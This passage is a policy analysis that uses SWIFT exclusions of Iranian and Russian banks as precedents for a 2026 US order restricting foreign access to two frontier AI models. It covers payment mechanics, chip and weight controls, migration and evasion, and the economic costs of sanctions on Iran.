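# SWIFT Exclusion as a Precedent for Restricting Access to Frontier AI Models

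## SWIFT, frontier models and what it means for a control to hold

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative based in Belgium whose network carries most payment instructions between banks in different countries. A group of 239 banks founded it in 1973 to replace telex. By its own count, it connected more than 11,500 institutions in 224 countries and territories by 2024 and carried about 53 million messages a day. Governments have used exclusion from the network as a sanction. European Union law cut off some Iranian banks in 2012 and selected Russian banks from 2022.

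A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and most people use one as a service that runs on someone else's computers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic disabled both for every customer in order to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Earlier export controls on AI had mostly dealt with chips and computing hardware. No government had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

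People now use the payment cases to reason about the AI case. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe the June order as a chokepoint closing. Drawing on the sanctions literature, they forecast that coercion will encourage states to exit and that repeated coercion will speed this up. If that's right, states that lose access to the strongest models will turn to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) or build their own, and each use of the control will weaken the next. Do the payment cases support this forecast, and how long can a government keep others away from a model or the means to run one? Both answers depend on how these systems work, starting with what SWIFT does and doesn't do.

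### How a payment crosses a border

Suppose a shop chain in Kenya owes a furniture maker in Vietnam $50,000. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, set out the general case of a payment in a third country's currency, and here it would run like this:

1. The shop chain tells its Kenyan bank to pay, and the bank takes the money out of the chain's account.
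2. The Kenyan bank has no account at the US central bank. It keeps its dollars at a bank in New York, its correspondent bank, and sends that bank a SWIFT message with the date, the currency, the amount and the parties.
3. The New York bank checks the payment against the rules on money laundering and sanctions, then lowers the Kenyan bank's balance.
4. It sends the dollars through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's settlement system, to a second New York bank, where the Vietnamese bank keeps *its* dollars. The Federal Reserve lowers one New York bank's balance and raises the other's. This is settlement.
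5. The second New York bank credits the Vietnamese bank, which credits the furniture maker.

SWIFT supplies a secure line and a standard format for payment instructions, so that a computer in New York can act on an instruction from Nairobi without a clerk reading it. It holds no accounts and settles no payments, so no money passes through it. According to SWIFT, on average 80 per cent of the time a cross-border payment takes comes after the instruction has left the network.

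If the Kenyan bank loses access to SWIFT, its dollars are still in New York, and the New York bank can still move them if it gets the instruction some other way and the law allows it. If the New York bank instead closes the account, the Kenyan bank can't use it to make payments, even if its SWIFT messages still arrive. Banks close such accounts even without a SWIFT ban. Regulators can hold a correspondent liable for lapses by the banks it serves, so small or risky customers often aren't worth keeping. Cipriani and colleagues report that the number of active correspondent banks fell by roughly 22 per cent between 2011 and 2019.

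European law makes the same distinction. The European Commission's guidance, *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023), states that the SWIFT prohibition binds the messaging provider and not the Russian banks. Those banks could still make payments for lawful trade by paper, fax or email, unless they were also under an asset freeze. These methods are slow. In the telex era, when messages were free-form text, a single cross-border transaction often took more than ten messages, plus laborious checks that the sender was genuine. A bank could probably work this way if it made a few very large payments, but not if it made thousands of small ones. In July 2025 the EU turned its messaging ban into a transaction ban, which, as Swift explains, forbids EU businesses to deal with the listed banks at all. By 2026 the European Commission counted more than 100 Russian banks under such bans.

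Being "cut off from SWIFT" can mean anything from losing a convenient messaging channel to losing accounts at the banks it connects to. Sanctions also cannot stop another country from building a parallel network that uses the same message formats, because SWIFT's standards are public.

### What a government can withhold in AI

An AI control can also take away different things, and they differ a good deal in whether anyone can take them back.

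| What the control denies | Who can switch it off | Can they take it back once given? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | The provider, or a government with authority over it | Yes, within hours |
| Model weights | The developer or its government, until a copy gets out | No, though the developer can keep back later versions |
| Chips a country owns | The governments of the firms that make and sell them, until delivery | Not by ordinary export controls, though sellers can refuse replacements |
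| Chips rented through a cloud | The cloud company, or a government with authority over it | Yes, by ending the rental |

With hosted access, the user sends a request and gets back an answer, while the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model) never leave the provider's servers. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on exporting weights would therefore not affect ordinary users. A hostile user can also benefit without having the weights. Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country who asks a public model for missile-guidance code. Ending access prevents further answers, but the user keeps those already received. Restoring access is about as easy as ending it, and international access to the more widely used of Anthropic's two models returned on 1 July.

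Model weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without further help from the developer. Once the weights are public, no government can recall the copies. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states to keep lawfully obtained weights, along with machines that can run them, rather than count on a download site staying open. However, a stored copy does not improve by itself after release.

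The computing power needed to train a frontier model costs far more than the computing power needed to run one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual unit for frontier training in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars, while domestic infrastructure to run existing models for government and critical services costs tens to low hundreds of millions. A chip control could therefore keep a country from training a frontier model but leave it able to run one that somebody else has published. The control on rented chips closes part of that gap, because a ministry that runs downloaded open weights on an American cloud can still lose access to the chips, even though it can't lose access to the model. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI.

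### Watching the hub and closing it

The usual theory for this comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), which starts from the observation that global networks tend to grow lopsided. Each bank that joined SWIFT made it more useful to the next one, so nearly every bank ended up connected to the same hub. Nobody designed the hub as a weapon, but a state with authority over it can use it as one in two ways.

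The chokepoint effect is the capacity to limit or penalise others' use of the hub. The panopticon effect is the capacity to read what passes through it. SWIFT has served both purposes. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance. It could do so because the cooperative kept a mirror data centre in Virginia. The exclusion of Iranian banks in 2012 was an example of the chokepoint effect.

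The two effects work against each other, because a bank that has left the network no longer sends messages that the Treasury can read. The same is true of hosted AI. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days when they used one of the two models, so that it could detect and stop misuse, but it cannot do this for a model running on someone else's machines.

Farrell and Newman set two conditions for either effect. The state must have physical or legal authority over the hub, and it must have domestic institutions that let it use that authority. They contrast this with the internet, where in 2019 they judged that Washington had the law and the agencies to collect data from American technology firms but not to make those firms cut other countries off. The June 2026 order looks like a change in the second condition, since Anthropic had always been an American company. The government had now used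 an export-control letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public rule-making, against a running service. The law may not extend that far. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, and that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them.

Farrell and Newman acknowledge limits to their theory. It doesn't work for markets without a hub, such as oil, where buyers can go elsewhere. It also suggests that states will stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the costs, and that those who fear exclusion will start looking for ways out. But Farrell and Newman explicitly decline to predict which strategies rivals will choose, so "coercion invites exit" is a reasonable reading of them but a much firmer claim than they made.

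### Three tests of whether a control holds

Arguments about whether SWIFT exclusion "worked" often go unresolved because people apply different tests. The tests are denial (whether the control keeps the target out), cost (whether exclusion hurts the target) and leverage (whether the target changes its policy). Scholarly definitions also differ in emphasis. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint is about restricting use, whereas Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a whole by the bargaining advantage it brings.

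In the older cases that Cipriani and colleagues collect, the economic cost of sanctions could be out of proportion to their leverage in either direction. Financial sanctions on South Africa in the late 1980s cost its economy an estimated 0.25 per cent of national product a year, or less. Apartheid ended anyway, though scholars still dispute how much the sanctions contributed. The United States and the United Nations froze the Taliban's foreign assets around the turn of the century, largely to make them hand over Osama bin Laden, but the Taliban never did. Iran is harder to judge. Its negotiators made lifting the SWIFT ban a priority in the nuclear talks, which is some evidence of leverage, but the ban was one part of a much larger body of sanctions.

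Denial is a harder test than it sounds because one has to specify what the target is kept out of. A Russian bank that sends its payment orders by fax is fully excluded from SWIFT but only partly excluded from international payments. Likewise, the June order denied foreigners two named models but was less effective at denying them what those models could do. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary against the order, cites a simulated cyber-attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute. A preview of one of the two models completed the attack in three of ten tries, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, completed it in two of ten, which is no real difference with so few tries.

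Whether a control holds also depends on how long it needs to last. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same performance would need only an eighth of the original computing power after two years. A control that denies a rival a fixed capability would therefore eventually stop working, even if nobody cheats. A control that keeps a rival some distance behind the frontier could last much longer, since the frontier moves too. Transformer concedes that an export control can create friction and delay, and a few months might be all a government needs if it wants to patch its systems before attackers get a new tool.

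A control should therefore be judged by whether it achieves its purpose. Anthropic's account of the June order does not suggest that Washington wanted any foreign government to change a policy. The stated worry was a way around the model's safeguards, so lack of leverage is not a fair criticism of the order. Leverage in AI has so far come more from granting access than from cutting it off. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as one of the conditions for getting American chips.

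### Migration and evasion

A target can still get what it wants through migration or evasion. Migration is a lasting shift to a substitute, and evasion is continued use of the restricted service through intermediaries or concealment. A bank that loses SWIFT migrates if it moves its traffic to another messaging network, and evades the restriction if it persuades a bank that is still connected to send SWIFT messages for it and hides whose money it is. In AI, a ministry that moves its work to a downloaded model that it runs on its own machines has migrated, while an engineer who reaches a blocked model through an account in a third country is evading the restriction.

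Both count as failures of denial, but they have opposite implications for the exit forecast. People evade because the restricted service is still better than anything else they can get, so widespread evasion is a sign of continued dependence. Evasion also leaves the provider with activity it can detect and cut off. Anthropic caught a largely automated espionage campaign in September 2025, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, because the operators were using its hosted model. If they had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no account to close.

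Migration is hard to establish. A government that adopts an open-weight model after an American cut-off may have been about to adopt it anyway, because it was cheap or handled the local language well. A country that builds a backup system but barely uses it has only prepared to migrate. Showing that exclusion caused a shift requires evidence of its timing, some idea of what users would otherwise have chosen and, most importantly, figures for how much they use the substitute.

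## Three views on what the SWIFT record predicts

Writers on AI controls disagree about what exclusion does. Some expect a cut-off to speed up the move to substitutes. Others think controls work despite leaks if governments apply them at the right points. There is also a case for disregarding the SWIFT record, because anyone can copy a published model and a country that leaves one supplier often comes to depend on another.

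Few of these writers argue from SWIFT itself. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues from American chip controls and never mentions SWIFT. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues from China's exports of telecoms equipment. Applying such arguments to SWIFT requires a premise that these writers have not defended, about how payments work or what happened to the banks.

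### Cut-offs speed migration

The argument runs as follows:

1. When a government cuts some users off, everyone else who depends on the same service learns that it could happen to them.
2. They then look for a supplier that this government cannot switch off.
3. Such suppliers exist, and what they offer is good enough and cheap enough to use.
4. Exclusion also pushes the target to build substitutes of its own, which other countries can then adopt.
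5. Banks reacted to SWIFT exclusion in the same way. (Graylin and Rosenwasser do not argue for this, but the comparison needs it.)
6. Therefore use moves to the substitutes and stays there, and the control reaches fewer users each time a government applies it.

Graylin, a fellow at Stanford, and Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, put most weight on what bystanders learn. They write that hundreds of millions of people have come to depend on commercial AI models, and that when Washington shows that access can vanish overnight, every foreign government and business learns that relying on American AI is a risk. The June order made this risk unusually clear because it shut out allies along with rivals. A SWIFT ban names particular banks, so a banker in Brazil can reasonably think that hers is safe, but a Brazilian customer of Anthropic had no such assurance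 in June.

Their evidence that exclusion leads to substitutes comes from American chip controls. They argue that after three years of tightening controls, the gap between Chinese and American AI had narrowed, and that the controls may have helped to narrow it by forcing Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. But the gap could also have narrowed despite the controls. To tell, we would need to know how fast Chinese developers would have caught up if they had had all the chips they wanted.

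Graylin and Rosenwasser have better evidence for their claim that sellers noticed the June order. The Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the next day and advertised it as free of borders. But a model like that takes more than a day to train, so the timing is evidence about marketing and little evidence of how many customers moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the rising use of Chinese models, but by their own figures the rise began in late 2024, so the June order can't have started it.

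Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, before the order, supports a weaker version of the argument. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects three results if governments restrict open-weight models themselves without offering a supervised alternative: people use AI through unofficial channels, countries rely more on foreign cloud companies, and demand moves to providers outside Western regulation. Only the last is migration, and relying more on foreign clouds is close to the opposite.

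Much of Gomes's evidence concerns evasion rather than a switch to substitutes. Gomes cites a chip-smuggling ring that the US Justice Department broke up and a survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited AI tools.

Gomes also expects that if a government restricts a model but provides a monitored cloud service with subsidised access, more users will stay where someone can audit them. Gomes prefers control through hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running. The paper therefore fits the migration view on restricting models, but is much closer to the rival view on chips.

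Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, goes further and treats the June order as a control that became unsustainable in under three weeks. In Cody's view, Washington's reversal showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But Cody also reports that the administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. The stated reason for the order was a way around the existing safeguards, so one could equally well conclude that the order had achieved its purpose.

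The same reasoning applies to a country that stops publishing its own open-weight models. According to an August 2026 commentary in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build a frontier model from scratch, so they will build on open ones. If America shut down its own open-weight development, they would build on Chinese models. In this version, users switch because one supplier leaves the market and another stays, whether or not they feel threatened.

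### Controls hold at the right points

People who expect controls to hold start from a more modest idea of what a control is for:

1. A control doesn't have to keep everyone out for ever. It succeeds if it keeps the target behind for long enough to be useful.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, so a ban on having them will fail.
3. Building the next model, or serving one to millions of people, takes things that nobody can download. These include large numbers of advanced chips and, for developers who are behind, a stronger model to learn from.
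4. Few companies supply these things, and some government has authority over each of them.
5. The substitutes for SWIFT, chiefly Russia's SPFS and China's CIPS, stayed inferior for years. (This premise, too, comes from outside the AI debate.)
6. Therefore denial at those points buys time, even if some of what is denied gets through.

If SPFS and CIPS did remain inferior to SWIFT for years, substitutes for frontier AI models still might not lag in the same way. A new payment network is of little use to a bank until other banks join it, which could account for the entire lag in payments, and a model doesn't have this problem. The argument for expecting a longer lag in AI is that a substitute model needs tens of thousands of scarce chips, whereas a substitute for SWIFT should be easier to build because SWIFT's message standards are public and a messaging network needs no rare hardware.

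*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states the general position that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a detailed programme along these lines in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026). It aims to manage the risks of Chinese models in America and slow down their developers. Remler does not discuss denying American models to sanctioned states, which is the question here.

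The programme's first step is for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, to test each new Chinese model and publish the results. Remler, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that the centre tested one prominent model within a week of its release but did not publish the results for months. In an earlier report, *Red Lines* (2026), Remler asks for a published assessment within 72 hours.

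The tests would then inform standards for trustworthy models. Compliance would be voluntary at first. Remler expects cloud companies and large buyers to adopt the standards, and the government to then write them into its contracts, as it did with security guidelines that now bind defence contractors.

The results would also give the Commerce Department grounds to bar American firms from hosting particular Chinese models or passing requests to their developers in China. The department has imposed both narrow and broad bans before. In 2024 it banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in January 2025 it prohibited a category of Chinese technology for internet-connected cars.

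None of these measures affects copies people already have. They target hosting, because most people use a model through a company that runs it, and a government can give orders to a company. They also have little direct effect abroad. An Indonesian ministry could keep running a Chinese model on its own machines whatever Washington told American cloud companies. To affect what such a ministry can get in future, Remler relies on making the next Chinese model harder to build, which would mean tighter chip controls and an end to unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

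People on both sides can cite Kimi K3 as evidence. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the model's weights in July 2026. Sharma reports that by independent measures it is within one generation of the American frontier, which suggests that the chip controls failed. But Remler cites Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, who has said that Moonshot had access to advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand, and that it distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build the model. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot still depended on American inputs, and stricter enforcement would have slowed it down. However, Moonshot got enough of those inputs to come close to the frontier, and controls that let that much through aren't causing much delay.

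Chinese policy on chips raises a further doubt. When Washington approved limited exports of the H200, an advanced AI chip, Beijing discouraged its own developers from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not in an all-out race to build the most powerful AI. Beijing's response also suggests that it will accept worse chips now to escape the chokepoint later. A target that thinks this way will use any delay before a control takes full effect to reduce its dependence, and it will be harder to hold back the next time.

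### SWIFT is a poor guide to AI

The case against the comparison can be set out like this:

1. A bank on a rival payment network can reach only the other banks that have joined, whereas a model works equally well for its first user and its millionth.
2. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can keep it and run it. Nobody can copy SWIFT's membership.
3. A country can therefore replace a model faster than a bank can replace SWIFT.
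4. However, a copied model ages. Running it and keeping up with newer ones takes chips, cloud services, trained engineers and further releases, and few suppliers can provide them.
5. Therefore the payment record makes leaving a supplier look harder than it is in AI, and tells us little about whom a country will depend on once it has left.

Woodward and Rogoyski supply part of this argument but don't accept all of it. They observe that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them, not a network. But they also write that frontier AI fits Farrell and Newman's template, and that the scramble for other suppliers after the June order matched what the template predicts. They therefore agree with Graylin and Rosenwasser about what cut-offs make people *want* to do. Unlike Graylin and Rosenwasser, they also look to other precedents and ask what a country gets when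 it leaves.

One of those precedents is encryption. American export rules in the 1990s treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon and limited its sale abroad. The controls failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry lobbied against the rules. Washington had largely dismantled them by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski also describe satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

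Woodward and Rogoyski call the GPS parallel close, and it supports the idea that bystanders react, since Europe was an ally that nobody had cut off. But getting around American control was much slower and more expensive with GPS than with encryption. Anyone could copy encryption software at almost no cost, while only governments with a great deal of money could launch their own satellites. Downloading and running a published AI model is like copying encryption software, while training a new frontier model is more like launching satellites. GPS also shows that those who build a second system can keep using the first.

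Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, generalises from the encryption case, arguing that export controls on intangible goods such as software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. The argument is strong for model weights but weaker for a hosted model, because users never receive the weights they would need to copy. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a related distinction between Western export controls in the Cold War, which restricted machines and blueprints, and the June order, which restricted access to a running service.

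Sharma examines what happens after a country has left its supplier. Washington tends to compare Chinese models to Huawei, the Chinese company that became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Sharma thinks the comparison fails for a model's weight file, which the supplier can't take back, but holds almost exactly for everything around the file.

Ethiopia is the main example. In 2006 the Chinese equipment maker ZTE offered it $1.5 billion in state-backed credit to build a national telecoms network, without the demands for economic liberalisation that Western lenders would have made. Ethiopia accepted because the deal left it in control, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But it had awarded enormous contracts without competition and would be repaying the debt for more than a decade. To regain bargaining power, it eventually had to split the next contract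 between ZTE and Huawei, so it still relied on Chinese companies.

Removing such equipment is expensive even for a rich country. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese equipment out of rural American networks. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years later. Sharma expects AI to gradually become similarly hard to replace. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to bring customers to its cloud business. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a model in August 2025 in a data format it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Switching gets harder as engineers learn these tools and as ministries adapt these models.

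Switching between Chinese and American AI isn't very hard at present. Sharma concedes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter is still choosing between suppliers. Southeast Asian developers deliberately use a mix of American and Chinese base models for the region's leading models, and Sharma suggests watching whether this stops. The claim about dependence is therefore a forecast, and the telecoms case shows only that something similar has happened before.

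The dependence could matter sooner if the suppliers of open weights stopped publishing. In Sharma's account, a country depends on its supplier for the next release. In the summer of 2026, Beijing was reported to be considering export controls on its developers' most advanced weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that China hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called both for more open source and for AI to be secure and controllable. That month Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. If China restricted its releases, a country that had switched from American hosted models to Chinese open ones could lose its supply of new models a second time.

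### Common ground

Nearly everyone accepts that published weights cannot be recalled. Even Remler, who favours the toughest measures, thinks a rushed ban on Chinese models would fail for that reason. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, and concerns whether controlling chips, hosting and future releases can make up for the inability to recall weights.

There is also wide agreement that most countries can't train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that only the United States and China can lead. Gomes argues that without large numbers of advanced chips, no amount of training, regulatory reform or national strategy will let a country build its own frontier model. A typical "national" model is instead somebody else's open-weight model, further trained on local data, so a country that chooses a domestic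 model over an open-weight one may still rely on foreign developers for its foundation.

Remler and Sharma both think that adopting Chinese models gives Beijing leverage over a country, but they want very different policies. Remler would respond with tests and restrictions. Sharma would have the United States offer its own open models, along with affordable computing power and financing, on terms that other governments could accept. Graylin and Rosenwasser also want American models to stay open to the world. They count every government that builds on a Chinese model as a loss for the United States, but don't ask whether Beijing could one day do to that government what Washington did in June.

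### What would decide between them

Six questions separate the views, and the payment record bears directly on only the first two.

1. How much did exclusion cost the banks and their countries? A high cost doesn't favour either side by itself, since a painful control gives the target both a bigger loss and a better reason to leave. What matters is whether the cost fell over time. If Iranian and Russian banks found ways to make it shrink, the control was wearing out. The cost of losing SWIFT is also hard to separate from the cost of the asset freezes and oil sanctions that came with it.

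2. How fast did the alternatives grow? If cut-offs speed migration, traffic on the alternatives should rise after each exclusion, including among banks that nobody had excluded. If the alternatives grew mainly on paper, controls held up better.

3. Do models resemble networks? This decides whether the answer about payment systems carries over to AI at all. If SPFS and CIPS lagged because too few banks had joined them, the lag is no guide to models. But banks may also have stayed away because they feared secondary sanctions, which penalise firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. That would carry over better, because a government could threaten cloud companies in the same way for hosting a forbidden model.

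4. Can governments enforce each kind of AI control? A single answer for "AI controls" would be misleading, since blocking an account, guarding a weight file and tracking a shipment of chips are such different jobs. For controls to buy time, only one of them has to hold, provided that there is no easy way around it.

5. How good and how secure are the substitutes? "Good enough" depends on the job. A model that lags by a year may be fine for translating official forms, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a trailing model leaves a country's cyber defenders short of parity with attackers who have a better one. Security also covers two separate worries. One is that the model is easy to hijack, which is among Remler's complaints about Chinese models, and the other is that its supplier will stop releasing new versions. A government might sensibly accept more of one risk to have less of the other.

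6. Who actually moves? Graylin and Rosenwasser are mostly concerned with bystanders, meaning allies, neutral governments and foreign companies. People who expect controls to hold are mostly thinking of the target. Both could be right about the same control. It might keep Russia two years behind the frontier while persuading Brazil and Japan to buy elsewhere, and whether that was a good bargain would depend on why the government had imposed it.

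## Iran's exclusion since 2012: what it cost and why it lasted

Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012, got it back in 2016 and lost it again in 2018. The effect of exclusion is hard to separate from that of other measures, because both times the banks lost access, governments also targeted Iran's oil, its central bank and the foreign banks that dealt with Iran.

### Two disconnections

The EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012), adopted on 15 March, banned the supply of financial messaging to people and organisations on an existing EU sanctions list. Swift (2012) called the disconnection "extraordinary and unprecedented" and set it for 16:00 GMT on 17 March. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number of banks at about 30. Iran's central bank was among those that lost access, but Iranian banks that weren't on the list could stay, so Europe didn't cut off the whole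 country.

American pressure had come first. Dubowitz (2018), of the Washington think tank FDD, recounts in *SWIFT Sanctions* that senators threatened SWIFT with sanctions over the objections of President Obama's Treasury. Treasury officials feared that SWIFT would stop sharing the records they used to trace terrorist finance. According to Dubowitz, who favoured the cut-off, SWIFT kept sharing them.

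In July 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, and Iranian banks reconnected to SWIFT. President Trump pulled the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, and the Treasury gave SWIFT until 4 November to disconnect the banks again. This time the EU opposed the American sanctions, but SWIFT still suspended some Iranian banks that November.

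In the 2000s, human rights groups urged SWIFT to remove banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, but it refused because no EU law required it to, as Cipriani and colleagues recount. By 2018, an American threat was enough to make SWIFT cut off Iranian banks without a European order. A US law of August 2012 allowed the Treasury to penalise the banks represented on SWIFT's board, so Washington could pressure the cooperative's owners while leaving the network running. The exclusion lasted largely because this pressure meant it no longer depended on the governments that had first ordered it. European efforts to keep trade going through a separate channel, INSTEX, brought Iran little relief.

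UN and EU sanctions returned in September 2025 under the deal's "snapback" clause. *Economic implications for Europe of a potential reintegration of Iran* (Ghodsi, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the most comprehensive set of sanctions on Iran to date. The paper was written just before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Economic figures from after that date reflect the war as well as the sanctions, so they are weak evidence of the effects of either disconnection from SWIFT.

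### What the sanctions cost

*U.S. and International Sanctions Have Adversely Affected the Iranian Economy* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, compares Iran with 23 countries that were in its region or similarly dependent on oil. Iran's oil export revenue fell by about 18 per cent between 2010 and 2012, while revenue in the comparison group rose by more than 50 per cent. Iran's economy shrank by 1.4 per cent in 2012, and the median economy in the group grew by 4.2 per cent. After allowing for Iran's past trends and for changes elsewhere, GAO estimates that inflation in 2012 was 12.6 percentage points higher than expected. Sanctions did not cause all of that increase, because Iran's cuts to energy subsidies in December 2010 also pushed up prices.

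The second round of sanctions hit harder, according to Fardoust (2020), in *Macroeconomic Impacts of US Sanctions (2017-2019) on Iran*:

| | 2012–2015 | 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports, barrels a day | About 1.2 million | Falling to about 0.5 million by 2020 |
| Oil and gas export revenue, a year | $55 billion | $40 billion |
| Average inflation | 22.8% | 36.1% |
| Total change in income per person | −11.6% over four years | −9.3% over two years |

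Fardoust, a former World Bank economist, concludes that income per person fell more than twice as fast in the second round, based on a fall of about 14 per cent in 2018 and 2019 given in the paper's summary. The paper's detailed results give the 9.3 per cent shown here, which makes the yearly decline only about one and a half times as fast. On either figure, income fell faster in the second round, even though Europe had not joined it. But Iran also entered that round with weaker public finances, and oil was cheaper than during most of the first. Fardoust also blames the government for putting off budget and banking reforms.

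Sanctions redirected trade as well as reducing it. The EU took over 20 per cent of Iran's exports in 2011 and less than 1 per cent in 2013. Ghodsi and colleagues estimate how much of such changes was due to sanctions using a gravity model, the standard statistical method for explaining how much pairs of countries trade. They find that the EU measures from 2012 onwards did more damage than earlier EU measures or those of other countries, and almost wiped out trade in services. They also treat the sanctions as an extra cost of trading, and estimate that removing them would cut that cost by roughly 60 to 80 per cent in key sectors such as chemicals and services, and by 40 to 50 per cent in mining and energy.

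Estimates of the effect on Iran's national income differ enormously. Ghodsi and colleagues calculate that lifting EU sanctions would eventually raise Iran's output by 82 per cent. A 2020 study that shares an author with theirs, summarised by Fardoust, put the gain in income per person from lifting sanctions at about 4.2 per cent. The 82 per cent figure is hard to believe because it comes from a model in which Iran's yearly exports to the EU rise to $478 billion, while a simpler calculation in the same report puts total trade between the two at $12.6 billion once sanctions are lifted.

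*Employment Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Nisticò, 2021) estimates that sanctions lowered the growth rate of Iranian manufacturing employment by 16.4 percentage points, equivalent to almost 18,000 lost jobs. The paper compares manufacturing industries by how much their imports changed, using the periods 2008–2010 and 2012–2014. The effect came mainly from labour-intensive industries and those that relied on imported parts and materials.

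### Why nobody knows SWIFT's share

These figures don't measure the cost of losing SWIFT alone, because other sanctions took effect at about the same time. In December 2011 a US law threatened foreign banks with the loss of their American accounts if they did significant business with Iran's central bank. In January 2012 the EU adopted an oil embargo and froze the central bank's assets. In February the United States blocked all Iranian banks' property within its jurisdiction. The SWIFT ban followed in March, and in July the US Treasury barred China's Bank of Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank from direct access to the American financial system for helping Iranian banks.

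Foreign banks had good reason to take the American threat seriously. GAO lists seven that forfeited a total of about $3.8 billion between 2009 and 2012 in cases involving Iran and other sanctioned countries. Some had deleted customers' names from payment messages so that filters at US banks wouldn't catch them, and Credit Suisse had given Iranian clients a pamphlet on how to avoid setting off the filters. After penalties like these, many banks refused Iranian business even when it wasn't clear that any sanction applied. Those refusals would have hurt Iranian banks even if they had kept their access to SWIFT.

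Statistical methods don't solve this problem. Farzanegan and Batmanghelidj (2023), in *Understanding Economic Sanctions on Iran*, survey studies that use "synthetic control", which models an unsanctioned Iran as a weighted mix of other countries. This can help separate the effects of sanctions from those of Iran's own economic mismanagement, but it can't separate the effects of two sanctions that began two months apart. Despite its title, Majd's *The cost of a SWIFT kick* (2018) estimates the cost of the whole 2012 package.

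Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in May 2016 to about 1.6 million by October 2018, according to Fardoust. More than a third of those exports had therefore gone before SWIFT disconnected Iran's banks for the second time. The drop shows that a threat from Washington could drive customers away while the banks could still use SWIFT. SWIFT may still have mattered, because buyers knew that the November deadline applied to banking as well as oil.

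The period of reconnection also supports this conclusion. Oil exports recovered quickly, but Ghodsi and colleagues observe that trade and investment often remained constrained even when sanctions were partly lifted, because banks still considered Iran too risky. But relief from other sanctions also helped less without a way to make payments. Dubowitz quotes a US official as saying in April 2015 that Iranians had complained throughout the interim agreement that relief meant little "without the ability to bank". Iran needed both SWIFT messaging and banks willing to deal with it, so it's probably a mistake to divide the damage neatly between the two.

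### Simulating a banking sanction

One way to separate banking sanctions from oil sanctions is to build a model of the economy and impose only one of them. Khabbazan and Farzanegan (2016), in *Household Welfare in Iran Under Banking Sanctions*, do this with a general equilibrium model, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. They represent banking sanctions by a number, S, that works in three ways:

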